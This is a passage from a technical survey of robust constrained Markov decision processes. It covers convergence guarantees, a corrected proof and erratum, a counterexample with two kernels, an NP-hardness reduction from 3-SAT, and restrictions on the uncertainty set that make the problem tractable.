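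- If the policy exceeds a limit by more than $\delta$, take a step that lowers the worst-case cost of that constraint.
- If it meets every limit to within $\delta$ but $J_0$ is more than $\delta$ above $y$, take a step that lowers $J_0$.
- If it meets every limit and the threshold to within $\delta$, save the policy and set $y$ to its objective cost.

The steps are mirror-descent updates, much as in RNPG.

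As printed in the pseudocode, the last rule changes the threshold but not the policy. A policy meets a threshold equal to its own cost, so with exact evaluation it passes the same test in the next iteration and never changes again. Starting from "always slow" with a high initial threshold, the algorithm would set the threshold to that policy's delay of 8 and keep the policy. The algorithm needs to follow this rule with a step that lowers $J_0$. CRPO, the algorithm that RRPO extends, takes such a step whenever the policy breaks no limit.

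With that addition, the method works on the delivery example. With $\delta=0.1$ and steps of 0.05 in $p$, the algorithm starts at $p=0$ and saves each new policy as the delay falls, up to $p=0.35$, where the delay is 7.3 and the hazard is 2.05. The next step, to $p=0.40$, gives a hazard of 2.2, which is outside the tolerance, so the algorithm steps back. It then alternates between the two and returns $p=0.35$. If the limit is lowered by $\delta$, the algorithm returns a policy that meets the original limit, $p=0.30$, with a hazard of 1.9 and a delay of 7.4. The method also works on the workshop example, despite the duality gap. If the machine starts with a policy that almost never leaves work, the algorithm raises $x$ until the limit is met to within $\delta$ and then alternates near $x=8/17$.

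The theorem for RRPO covers uncertainty sets of limited size. Let the diameter $c$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions that any two kernels in the set give for the same state and action. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) In the workshop example, $c=1/2$. Ma and colleagues bound both the expected excess in objective cost and the largest violation after $T$ iterations by a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term of order $c$. They assume that the evaluation errors also shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under its worst kernel. More iterations reduce only the first term, so the guarantee gives an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations only if $c$ is of order $\varepsilon$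 or smaller.

The first version of the paper had no term in $c$. A discussion on the peer-review site OpenReview revealed that the proof used an upper bound that fails when the bounded quantity is negative. Ma and colleagues corrected the theorem and describe the mistake in the current version.

The condition on $c$ is restrictive when the horizon is long. The corrected comparison of two policies contains a term equal to $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the distance between a policy's state frequencies under two kernels. That distance is at most $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.01$, the term can be as large as 18, although no total cost can exceed 10.

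A planner who ignores the uncertainty is guaranteed to do better than this bound. If no next-state distribution changes by more than $c$, the total cost of a fixed policy changes by at most $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 0.9 for the same numbers. The planner can pick any one kernel from the set and solve the ordinary CMDP by linear programming. Every policy that is safe under all kernels is also safe under this one, so the CMDP's optimum is at most $v^*$. In the worst case, the resulting policy costs at most $v^*+0.9$ and exceeds each limit by at most 0.9. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs should have a bound with the same dependence on $c$. Their theorem is therefore no reason to prefer RRPO to planning for a single kernel, but the delivery example is, since planning for environment A alone leads to a hazard of 4.

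## How hard is it to find a safe, near-optimal policy?

The epigraph, single-maximum and rectified forms all still require minimising over policies, which their algorithms do in small downhill steps. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) show that such steps can fail to reach the optimum, although several published theorems seemed to guarantee success for almost any uncertainty set. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no other efficient method can find the optimum in general.

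### What a descent proof has to supply

A worst-case cost is smooth where a single kernel is worst and has a kink where several kernels tie for worst. At a kink, the cost under each tied kernel has its own gradient, and every weighted average of those gradients is a subgradient. Projected subgradient descent replaces the gradient in the policy gradient method with one of these subgradients.

Standard theory covers this method for any compact uncertainty set, as long as the algorithm can find a worst-case model for each policy. It guarantees that at least one of the first $T$ policies is close to a nearly stationary policy, from which no small step lowers the cost at a noticeable rate. This is measured by the gradient of a smoothed version of the cost, and the bound on that gradient shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and two actions, the bound is about $12{,}650/T^{1/4}$, so it takes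 about $2.6\times10^{16}$ steps to fall below 1.

A stationary policy can still be a bad one. Subgradient dominance is the property that rules this out. The worst-case cost $J$ has it if there is a constant $D$ such that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')\ \le\ D\,G(\pi),\qquad G(\pi)=\min_{g}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big)\,g(s,a),$$

where $g$ ranges over the subgradients at $\pi$. The inner maximum is the largest drop in cost that the slope $g$ predicts for a move to another policy, and $G(\pi)$ uses the subgradient that predicts the smallest drop. If $G(\pi)=0$, the policy is stationary, and dominance then makes it optimal.

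Ordinary MDPs have this property with $D=1/\big((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)\big)$ if every state has a positive starting probability $\mu(s)$. With ten equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, $D$ is 100. If a robust problem also has the property, the stationarity guarantee implies an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Earlier convergence proofs for general uncertainty sets relied on this inference from stationarity to near-optimality.

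### Two kernels are enough for a trap

The counterexample is a robust MDP with no constraints, three states and two transition kernels. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1. It incurs a cost of 1 when it leaves $s_+$ and no other costs.

| State and action | Next state under $P_1$ | Next state under $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
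| $s_1$, $a_2$ | $s_+$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$, $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$, $a_2$ | $s_2$ | $s_+$ |
| $s_+$, either | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |

The policy "always $a_1$" settles in $s_1$ under $P_1$ and in $s_2$ under $P_2$. It incurs a cost only if it starts in $s_+$, and its worst-case cost is 0.1. The policy "always $a_2$" also incurs a cost if it starts in the dangerous state, which is $s_1$ under $P_1$ and $s_2$ under $P_2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, its worst-case cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$.

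Changing "always $a_2$" to play $a_1$ with a small probability $x$ in $s_1$ postpones the visit to $s_+$ under $P_1$ and lowers the cost by about $0.04x$. Under $P_2$, the same change moves the agent from a safe state into the dangerous one and raises the cost by about $7.33x$. Playing $a_1$ with a small probability $y$ in $s_2$ has the same effects with the kernels exchanged. When both changes are made, the average change in cost across the two kernels is about $3.64(x+y)$. The larger change is at least that, so the worst-case cost rises in every direction. "Always $a_2$" is therefore a strict local minimum, with a worst-case cost five times that of the optimum. Kitamura and colleagues also prove that descent from this policy with a small step size $\eta$ never changes any action probability by more than $3\eta$.

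Among policies that play $a_1$ with the same probability in both states, the cost rises from 0.505 at "always $a_2$" to about 1.94 at a probability of 0.47, then falls to 0.1. Over nearly half of this range, small steps that reduce the cost therefore lead towards the worse policy, "always $a_2$". No constant $D$ can make the dominance inequality hold, because $G$ is zero at "always $a_2$" while the cost there is 0.405 above the optimum.

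### The false step and the erratum

The same example shows where the proof for the epigraph method goes wrong. The proof correctly begins by applying the dominance property of ordinary MDPs to each worst kernel separately and taking the better of the resulting bounds. The gradient under $P_1$ predicts a drop of 0.0405 from switching to $a_1$ in $s_1$, and the gradient under $P_2$ predicts the same drop from switching in $s_2$. With $D=100$, the bound on the distance from the optimum is 4.05, and the true distance, 0.405, is within that bound.

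The proof then replaces the set of two gradients with the set of all their weighted averages, which is what the definition of $G$ requires, and claims that the minimum stays the same. But the equal-weight average predicts no drop at all, since each kernel objects to the other's improvement. The claimed identity would give a distance of at most zero. One line is enough to refute it in general:

$$\min_{y\in\{-1,1\}}\ \max_{x\in[-1,1]}xy\ =\ 1\ >\ 0\ =\ \min_{y\in[-1,1]}\ \max_{x\in[-1,1]}xy.$$

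Whoever must choose $y$ from $\{-1,1\}$ loses 1 either way, but the average of the two choices, $y=0$, loses nothing.

An earlier proof, by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik (2023), fails for a different reason. It bounds a policy's distance from the optimum by a constant times the negative of the sum of a subgradient's components. When costs are non-negative, every component is non-negative, so the bound is zero or negative and can hold only at a policy that is already optimal.

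Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, objected to the same proof because it assumes that each policy has finitely many worst kernels, which is hard to check in practice. The counterexample shows that the proof fails even with two. Their own argument takes a step much like the false identity when it infers from a subgradient close to zero that some single worst kernel has a gradient close to zero. Their conclusion for convex uncertainty sets lacks a valid proof, but the two-kernel example doesn't refute it, because an adversary who may mix the two kernels equally can raise the cost of "always $a_2$" to 3.17.

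The epigraph paper by Kitamura and colleagues (2024) now has an erratum on its first page. It identifies the false equation, cites the 2026 work and states that the paper's main result, the $1/\varepsilon^4$ guarantee, is incorrect. Of the four approaches the paper compares, only the epigraph method had a guarantee for RCMDPs, so now none of them has one.

### From a logical formula to a set of limits

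A broken proof doesn't rule out a better algorithm, but the hardness theorem does for stationary policies, by a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT instance is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) turn any such formula into an RCMDP that has a safe stationary policy exactly when such an assignment exists.

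Take the formula

$$(u\vee v\vee w)\wedge(\neg u\vee\neg v\vee\neg w)$$

and $\gamma=1/2$. The RCMDP has an initial state, a state for each clause and a state for each variable. A run goes as follows:

1. From the initial state, the adversary sends the agent to a clause state. It may choose a different clause for each of the agent's actions, so the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.
2. In the clause state, the agent picks one of the clause's three literals and moves to the state of that variable.
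3. The agent stays in the variable state for ever, and at every step it chooses "true" or "false".

The objective cost is always zero. Each clause has its own constraint, with the following costs per step:

| State and action | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause state 1 | $2/3$ | 0 |
| Clause state 2 | 0 | $2/3$ |
| $u$, $v$ or $w$, "true" | $2/3$ | 1 |
| $u$, $v$ or $w$, "false" | 1 | $2/3$ |

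In a variable state, a constraint's cost is $2/3$ if the action makes the literal in its clause true, 1 if the action makes it false, and 0 if the variable doesn't occur in the clause. The cost in the clause state determines which kernel the adversary chooses. Constraint 1 has a total cost of at least $4/3$ from clause state 1, whatever the agent does, and at most 1 from clause state 2. The worst kernel for constraint 1 therefore always leads to clause state 1, and the worst kernel for constraint 2 likewise leads to clause state 2.

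Let $q_m$ be the probability that the agent, coming from clause state $m$, makes the literal it picked true. Adding up the discounted costs gives

$$J_m=\frac23+\frac{1-q_m}{6},$$

and both limits are set at $2/3$. A policy meets limit $m$ only if $q_m=1$. For this formula that is possible. The agent always plays "true" in $u$ and "false" in $v$, and it picks $u$ from the first clause state and $\neg v$ from the second.

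The difficulty is that clauses share variable states, and a stationary policy cannot play "true" for one clause and "false" for another at the same state. Suppose the agent went to $u$ from both clause states and played "true" there with probability $p$. Then the first limit would be exceeded by $(1-p)/6$ and the second by $p/6$, so at least one would be exceeded by $1/12$ or more.

The eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each pattern of negations, form a formula with no satisfying assignment, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Any stationary policy defines an assignment in which a variable is true if the policy plays "true" in that variable's state with probability above $1/2$. In the clause that this assignment makes false, the policy makes each of the three literals true with probability at most $1/2$, so $q_m\le1/2$ and the policy breaks that clause's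 limit by at least $1/12$. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every variable state breaks all eight limits by exactly $1/12$.

The argument works for any formula and any discount factor. In general, making a literal true costs $1/(2-\gamma)$ per step, the limit is $\gamma/\big((2-\gamma)(1-\gamma)\big)$, and an unsatisfiable formula forces every stationary policy to break some limit by at least

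$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

An RCMDP built from $M$ clauses and $k$ variables has $1+M+k$ states and can be written down in polynomial time. A polynomial-time test for the existence of a safe stationary policy would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Allowing a small excess doesn't make the problem easier, because either some policy meets every limit or every policy exceeds at least one by a fixed amount. As a fraction of the limit, that amount is $\gamma(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 12.5% at $\gamma=0.5$, 4.5% at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5% at $\gamma=0.99$. The construction therefore doesn't show that the problem is hard for a designer with a long horizon who can accept an excess of 1%.

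Kitamura and colleagues first prove a version with a single cost and no constraints, in which each clause has its own kernel. That kernel determines both which clause state comes first and which action is costly in each variable state, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. In the RCMDP, the separate cost tables provide this coupling instead. Each constraint is evaluated under its own worst-case kernel, and together the constraints restrict the policy as a non-rectangular adversary would.

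### Checking a policy is easy, finding one is not

The older hardness result for robust MDPs, by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), concerns a different task, evaluating a given policy. As Li and colleagues restate it, this task is strongly NP-hard even when the non-rectangular uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron. The difficulty is in finding the worst-case transition kernel for the fixed policy. Gradient methods can stop at a kernel that isn't the worst and so underestimate the worst-case cost. Li and colleagues saw this with a deterministic method on small grid worlds, where a randomised search found worst-case costs up to 80% higher.

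Rectangularity removes this obstacle. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, a 2026 paper, proves that comparing a deterministic stationary policy's worst-case value with a threshold takes polynomial time when the uncertainty set is an (s,a)-rectangular polytope. The check is even simpler in the 3-SAT construction, because the worst kernel for each constraint is known in advance. A safe policy can therefore be verified quickly, but finding one is hard even with access to exact worst-case costs and subgradients. The earlier convergence theorems assumed such access, so the known hardness results had seemed not to apply to them.

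Grand-Clément and colleagues find that evaluation is the hard part of solving robust MDPs without constraints. If dynamic programming can evaluate every stationary policy, an optimal stationary policy can also be computed efficiently. This result does not extend to RCMDPs. In the 3-SAT construction, dynamic programming easily evaluates each constraint, but finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

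Two related problems are also hard. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) proves that finding one strategy to meet several objectives under every resolution of interval uncertainty is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It deals with reachability and reward objectives, so its theorem doesn't transfer directly to discounted limits. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers robust regret, the most a policy can lose compared with the best policy for the true kernel. Minimising it is NP-hard on (s,a)-rectangular sets, even when every uncertain transition is a choice between two next states. So rectangularity makes the plain worst-case cost easy to minimise, but it doesn't make every robust goal easy to optimise.

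### How far the hardness reaches

The theorem covers RCMDPs with an (s,a)-rectangular set, stationary policies and any number of constraints. The construction shows what happens when these conditions change. Except for the remark on starting states, the conclusions below are inferences from the construction that Kitamura and colleagues do not state.

The construction uses one constraint per clause, so the number of constraints grows with the formula. With at most three constraints, it can encode only three clauses, few enough to try every assignment by hand. The proof therefore doesn't settle the complexity for a small fixed number of constraints, which is the usual case in practice. With one constraint, deciding whether a safe policy exists is easy because it only requires minimising $J_1$, which is an ordinary robust MDP problem. Finding an optimal safe policy involves two worst-case costs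 at once, the objective and the constraint, and the proof doesn't show whether this is hard.

An agent that remembers which clause state it came from can play "true" in $u$ after the first clause and "false" after the second. It then makes every literal it picks true and meets every limit exactly, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For the eight-clause formula, it has a cost of $2/3$ in all eight constraints, where the best stationary policy has $3/4$. It needs to remember only the clause number. One could also write that number into the state, which would create up to $M$ copies of each variable state, and the enlarged problem would have an obvious stationary solution. The proof therefore covers only policies without memory and leaves open how hard RCMDPs are when policies may use their history.

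The hardness also applies to Markovian policies, which Grand-Clément defines as policies that depend only on the current state and the time. The agent always reaches its variable state at the second step, so the time gives no information about the clause. Playing "true" at some times and "false" at others has the same discounted cost as playing "true" with some fixed probability.

*Mixture policies.* Drawing a stationary policy at random reduces the violations but does not remove them. No policy can bring any constraint cost in the construction below its limit, so violations in one constraint cannot cancel against slack in another. If the formula is unsatisfiable, each stationary policy has a total violation, summed over the constraints, of at least $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$. The average over the mixture is at least as large, and so the mixture breaks some limit by at least

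$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)M}.$$

Whether the adversary moves before or after the draw makes no difference, because each constraint has the same worst kernel for every policy. In the eight-clause example with $\gamma=1/2$, the best mixture draws one of the eight assignments with equal probability. It exceeds every limit by $1/48$, a quarter of the best stationary policy's excess. Since the bound shrinks with $M$, the proof doesn't show that a fixed tolerance is hard to reach with mixtures. But it does exclude any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$, since one could set $\varepsilon$ below the bound and decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

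Minimising the Lagrangian over policies is also NP-hard, even when only deterministic policies are allowed. With a zero objective and a multiplier of 1 on every constraint, the Lagrangian equals the total violation, whose minimum is zero if the formula is satisfiable and at least $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$ if not. The policy player in the repeated game of Zhang and colleagues has to minimise the Lagrangian, so each round can contain an intractable step, even though strong duality holds over mixtures.

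Finding a near-optimal policy remains hard even when a strictly safe policy is known. Many convergence theorems assume that such a policy exists, staying well below every limit, but the construction has none. We can add one by giving the agent another action in the initial state, "withdraw", which leads to a state with no constraint costs and an objective cost of 1 per step. Always withdrawing has a constraint cost of zero against limits of $2/3$. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent never needs to withdraw and the optimal objective cost is 0. Otherwise, some constraint cost would be at least $3/4$ without withdrawal, so the agent must withdraw with probability at least $1/9$ to bring it down to $2/3$. At $\gamma=1/2$, the optimal objective cost is then at least $1/9$. An algorithm that found an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for some $\varepsilon$ below $1/21$ could therefore determine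 whether the formula is satisfiable.

The problem is just as hard for convex (s,a)-rectangular sets. In the construction, the adversary picks from a finite list of clause states. Letting it randomise among them changes no worst-case cost, because the agent never returns to the initial state and each cost is linear in the adversary's probabilities at that state. The agent also always starts in the initial state, whereas proofs for descent methods usually require every state to be a possible start. Kitamura and colleagues note that one can give every state a small starting probability and the problem stays hard, though at a smaller tolerance.

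### What the earlier guarantees can still mean

Convergence to a stationary point is unaffected. Wang and colleagues claim only this for their Lagrangian method, and Li and colleagues prove a stationarity lemma for their algorithm without using the doubtful step. But such a result can guarantee little, since "always $a_2$" is a stationary point in the two-kernel example.

Other theorems rest on assumptions that exclude the hard instances. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, assume that the adversary cannot raise any nominal transition probability by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. In the 3-SAT construction the adversary can send the agent to any clause state with certainty, so each clause state would need a nominal probability above $\gamma$. Nominal probabilities sum to one, so there would have to be fewer than $1/\gamma$ clauses, which means only one when $\gamma=1/2$. Their rate of order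 $1/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore compatible with the hardness theorem, whether or not their proof is correct, but only because the assumption keeps the adversary very weak.

The error bound of Ma and colleagues grows with the diameter of the uncertainty set. It gives no useful guarantee here because the adversary can move all the probability from one clause state to another, which makes the diameter 1, the largest possible value. Older work on non-rectangular sets is also restricted to small uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe an efficient approximation scheme by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that is accurate only for small sets. The error bound for Li and colleagues' own deterministic evaluation method grows with the set's distance from rectangularity.

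Bossens and Nitanda's mirror-descent rate assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, but the "withdraw" action shows that this assumption alone does not rule out the hard instances.

When the epigraph method's inner descent gets stuck at a suboptimal policy, it overestimates the smallest achievable violation, and the bisection may reject a threshold that some policy could meet. If evaluation is exact, the method never accepts a threshold that no policy can meet, because it accepts one only after finding a policy that meets it and all the limits. An implementation that saves this policy therefore has a safe policy with a known worst-case cost, though that cost may be far higher than necessary. The search may also end without finding a safe policy even though one exists.

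## Which restrictions make the problem tractable?

In the 3-SAT construction, each constraint has its own worst-case kernel, and one stationary policy must perform well under all of them. This difficulty disappears if a single kernel is enough to calculate every worst-case cost, which happens when only the costs are uncertain or when the same kernel is worst for the objective and all constraints. The RCMDP is then a convex or linear programme in one occupancy measure. Other conditions make descent reliable for a single worst-case objective, but may not be enough when two constraints have different worst-case kernels.

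### Known transitions, uncertain costs

Suppose the kernel $P$ is known, but each cost $c_n$ may be any function in a set $\mathcal C_n$. Every policy then has just one occupancy measure $d$, and its worst-case costs are

$$J_n=\max_{c\in\mathcal C_n}\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Each sum is linear in $d$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The RCMDP is therefore the convex programme of minimising $t$ over $d$ and $t$, subject to the balance equations, $J_0\le t$ and $J_n\le b_n$. If some policy satisfies $J_n<b_n$ for every $n$, the proof of strong duality for ordinary CMDPs also applies here. Grand-Clément works out the version with one objective, and the limits $J_n\le b_n$ only add constraints of the same kind as $J_0\le t$.

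If every $\mathcal C_n$ is finite, the programme is linear, with one row per cost function. The delivery example has this form. The vehicle makes a single choice, so we can count the delay and hazard at that moment and treat the two environments as two possible cost tables. Minimising $t$ subject to $8-2p\le t$, $7-5p\le t$ and $1+3p\le 2$ again gives $p=1/3$ and $t=22/3$. This is why the delivery example has no duality gap. The workshop example does not have this form, because the uncertain $q$ affects how often the machine returns to the state where it has a choice.

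A polyhedral set $\mathcal C_n=\{c: Gc\le h\}$ contains infinitely many cost functions, but linear programming duality turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\max_{Gc\le h}\ d^\top c\ =\ \min_{z\ge0,\ G^\top z=d}\ h^\top z.$$

The limit $J_n\le b_n$ holds exactly when some $z\ge0$ satisfies $G^\top z=d$ and $h^\top z\le b_n$. These conditions are linear in $d$ and $z$ together, so a standard solver can handle them. The same step usually gives a convex programme for sets with finitely many convex constraints.

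None of this requires rectangularity. Suppose a vehicle picks one of two roads, each with a hazard of 1, and roadworks add a total of 2 units of hazard, split between the roads in an unknown way. Always taking the same road has a worst-case hazard of 3, but tossing a coin lowers it to 2. A rectangular set would also have to allow 2 extra units on both roads at once, and then every policy would have a worst-case hazard of 3. When costs are uncertain, the model can therefore link them realistically across states and actions with little extra computation.

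Stationary policies suffice here, provided that the decision-maker does not see the costs during the run. Restated in terms of costs, an example from Grand-Clément has one state and two actions. One action costs 0 and the other costs 1 each time, but the decision-maker does not know which is which. At $\gamma=0.9$, no stationary policy can guarantee a total cost below 5. A decision-maker who sees the first cost can avoid the expensive action from then on, which reduces the expected total to 0.5. This advantage disappears if the set also contains all weighted averages of the two cost tables, because the adversary can then set both costs to $1/2$, and seeing them does not help the decision-maker choose.

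The problem becomes difficult again when transitions are uncertain. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) starts from a CMDP whose transition probabilities may deviate from the observed ones. Duality removes the inner maximisations there too, but the resulting problem contains products of unknowns and is not convex. Even evaluating a policy can be hard if the uncertain costs depend on the transitions. In a construction by Grand-Clément, the adversary chooses the probability of moving to each vertex of a graph, and the cost of arriving at a vertex is the total probability of moving to its neighbours. The worst-case cost is $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest set of vertices that are all neighbours of each other. Finding $k$ is NP-hard, even though the uncertainty set is a convex, s-rectangular polytope.

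Restricting uncertainty to the costs suits problems where engineers trust the dynamics but not the estimates of harm. For example, a warehouse robot may move predictably while its designers disagree about how serious each kind of collision would be. The restriction does not cover Wang and colleagues' drone, whose real dynamics differ from the simulated ones.

### One kernel that is worst for every cost

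Now suppose the transitions are uncertain, but the uncertainty set contains a kernel $\hat P$ that is worst for the objective and every constraint under every policy. Then $J_n(\pi)=J_{c_n,\hat P}(\pi)$ for every $n$ and $\pi$, so the RCMDP is equivalent to the CMDP with kernel $\hat P$ and has the same optimal value and policies. It can therefore be solved by that CMDP's linear programme, which has $|S||A|$ variables.

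The best-known case is the contamination set of Zhang and colleagues, in which nature can arbitrarily redirect a fraction $R$ (they write $\beta$) of each nominal distribution $P^{o}(\cdot\mid s,a)$. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends these sets for systems subject to random disturbances, attacks or outliers in the data.

Nature does most damage by moving the whole fraction to the state with the highest future cost. For a fixed policy, this adds the same amount, $\gamma R\max_{s'}V_n(s')$, to the Bellman equation of every state. Solving the equation gives

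$$J_n(\pi)=J_n^{\rho}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s V_n^{\rho}(s),\qquad \rho=\gamma(1-R),$$

where $J_n^\rho$ and $V_n^\rho$ are the policy's ordinary costs under the nominal kernel with the smaller discount factor $\rho$.

When there are no limits, the extra term does not affect which policy is best, because the optimal policy for discount factor $\rho$ minimises the cost from every state at once. Wang, Ho and Petrik prove this in an appendix to *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) and take it as a sign that contamination sets have limited use, because the robust policy is just the optimal policy for a shorter horizon. The term does matter once limits are added, because policies can differ in their worst state and its cost.

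Zhang and colleagues' failure state $f$ removes this dependence. It is absorbing, and every cost $c_n$ has its highest value $\bar c_n$ there, so the common worst kernel is

$$\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)=(1-R)\,P^{o}(\cdot\mid s,a)+R\,\mathbf 1_f,$$

where $\mathbf 1_f$ is a certain jump to $f$. The extra term becomes the constant $\gamma R\,\bar c_n/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\rho)\big)$. One can therefore solve a CMDP with the nominal kernel, discount factor $\rho$ and limits reduced by this constant.

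### A machine that can break down

Take a machine that starts at work. At each step it either keeps working or, with probability $x$, goes to the workshop, from which it returns to work. Let $\gamma=1/2$ and $R=1/5$, so that $\rho=2/5$.

| State | Lost output per step | Hazard per step | Nominal next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 0 | $1/2$ | work or workshop |
| Workshop | 1 | 0 | work |
| Broken | 1 | 1 | broken |

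The broken state is worst for both costs, so $\hat P$ breaks the machine with probability $1/5$ at every step. Under $\hat P$ the machine spends $25/(15+6x)$ discounted steps at work, $10x/(15+6x)$ in the workshop and $1/3$ broken. Hence

$$J_0=\frac13+\frac{10x}{15+6x},\qquad J_1=\frac13+\frac{25}{30+12x}.$$

With a hazard limit of 1, the optimum is $x=5/8$. The machine then spends $4/3$ discounted steps at work and $1/3$ in the workshop, and its lost output is $2/3$. A planner who ignores contamination would never send the machine to the workshop, because the nominal hazard of that policy is exactly 1, but its worst-case hazard is $7/6$, which is above the limit.

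Now suppose a broken machine is harmless, so that its hazard is 0 instead of 1, and let the limit be $4/5$. Nature still maximises lost output by breaking the machine, but it now maximises hazard by keeping the machine working. The correct worst-case hazard is $5/(5+2x)$, whereas $\hat P$ gives $25/(30+12x)$, which is a sixth lower.

| Method | $x$ | Worst-case lost output | Hazard under $\hat P$ | Worst-case hazard (limit 0.8) |
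|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP with kernel $\hat P$ | $5/48$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| RCMDP | $5/8$ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.8 |

The reduced problem therefore returns a policy that exceeds the limit by 20%. The RCMDP itself is still easy to solve here because it has a single unknown, but the solution now requires two kernels.

Contamination sets do not make the problem tractable without a common worst state, such as the failure state. Larger instances without one can be as hard as those with any other uncertainty set, because the 3-SAT construction carries over. The run starts in a cost-free idle state and stays there under the nominal kernel. Constraint $m$ has a cost of $1/(1-\rho)$ in clause state $m$. In the state of a variable from that clause, its cost is 1 per step if the action makes the literal false and 0 if it makes the literal true. Clause state $m$ is then always a worst state for constraint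 $m$, and $J_m$ reaches its lowest possible value only if the agent picks a literal that its own actions make true. With the limits set at these lowest values, a safe stationary policy exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

### Is a universal failure state realistic?

Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption commonly satisfied, because a simulator or real system often has an end state where the reward is zero and all constraints are violated. This describes a crash that ends the task and counts as the worst outcome for every constraint, but not a system in which stopping is safe. A robot that has shut down does no work but cannot hit anyone, so the worst state for the objective differs from the worst state for the constraint, as with the harmless broken machine.

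A designer could restore the assumption by assigning the maximum hazard to a shutdown, but the policy would then avoid safe shutdowns. Even where the assumption is natural, it can use up most of the safety budget. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.01$, the constant subtracted from each limit is 49.7% of the largest possible total cost. No policy can meet a limit below that level, because nature breaks the system after 100 steps on average.

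*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that contamination sets allow transitions to states the system could not reach in one step, and proposes sets that allow transitions only to neighbouring states. These sets are more physically plausible, but they contain the common kernel $\hat P$ only if the system can fail directly from every state. From states where it cannot, the worst neighbour may depend on the policy and the cost.

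### Two conditions for successful descent

Kitamura and colleagues (2026) ask when a worst-case cost has no bad stationary points. Their setting is a robust MDP whose adversary picks a cost function and a kernel together. They prove subgradient dominance, with the same constant $D$ as in an ordinary MDP, if every state is a possible start and one of these conditions holds:

- *Unique kernel.* For each policy, all worst-case models share one kernel, though they may have different cost functions.
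- *Robust action-value function.* For each policy, one of the worst-case models has a $Q(s,a)$ at least as high as that of every other worst-case model, for all states and actions.

If the kernel is unique, the gradients of the tied cost functions all weight the states by the same visit frequencies, so an average of these gradients is the gradient of an averaged cost function. If this gradient gives no direction of improvement, the policy is optimal for the averaged cost. Any other policy has an averaged cost at least as high, and its worst-case cost is at least its averaged cost, so the original policy is also optimal for the worst case.

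With a robust action-value function, an action that improves on the current policy under this function also improves on it under every other worst-case model. The change is therefore an improvement according to all the gradients, so they cannot cancel. In the example with two kernels and a trap at "always $a_2$", each kernel has an improving change that makes the policy worse under the other kernel, so both conditions fail.

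Neither condition implies the other. If all costs are zero, two different kernels are both worst, but their action-value functions are identical. Conversely, suppose the kernel is known and there are two cost functions, one that assigns a cost to the first action and one that assigns an equal cost to the second. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability has the same total cost under both functions, but neither action-value function is higher everywhere.

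Problems with uncertain costs and known transitions satisfy the unique-kernel condition. Robust MDPs with one cost and an (s,a)-rectangular or r-rectangular uncertainty set satisfy the other condition. Dynamic programming can also solve the s-rectangular case when the set is convex, but Kitamura and colleagues only conjecture that this case has subgradient dominance. They give an instance that has subgradient dominance even though it violates both conditions.

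For an RCMDP, the relevant function is the maximum in the epigraph method's inner loop, where the adversary chooses among the objective and the constraints. If the transitions are known, or the objective and constraints share a worst-case kernel, this function satisfies subgradient dominance, and the epigraph method regains the guarantee of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ that its erratum withdrew. This guarantee is only of theoretical interest. With ten equally likely starting states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound for a single worst-case cost is about $4\times10^{31}$ steps to come within 0.1 of the minimum, whereas the linear programme for a CMDP of that size has 20 variables.

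### Why a regularised adversary is not enough

A common way to make the worst-case kernel unique is to charge the adversary for departing from the nominal kernel. One version that Kitamura and colleagues discuss lets the adversary pick any next-state distribution but subtracts $\tau$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal one. (The divergence is a measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions.) The adversary's best choice is then unique:

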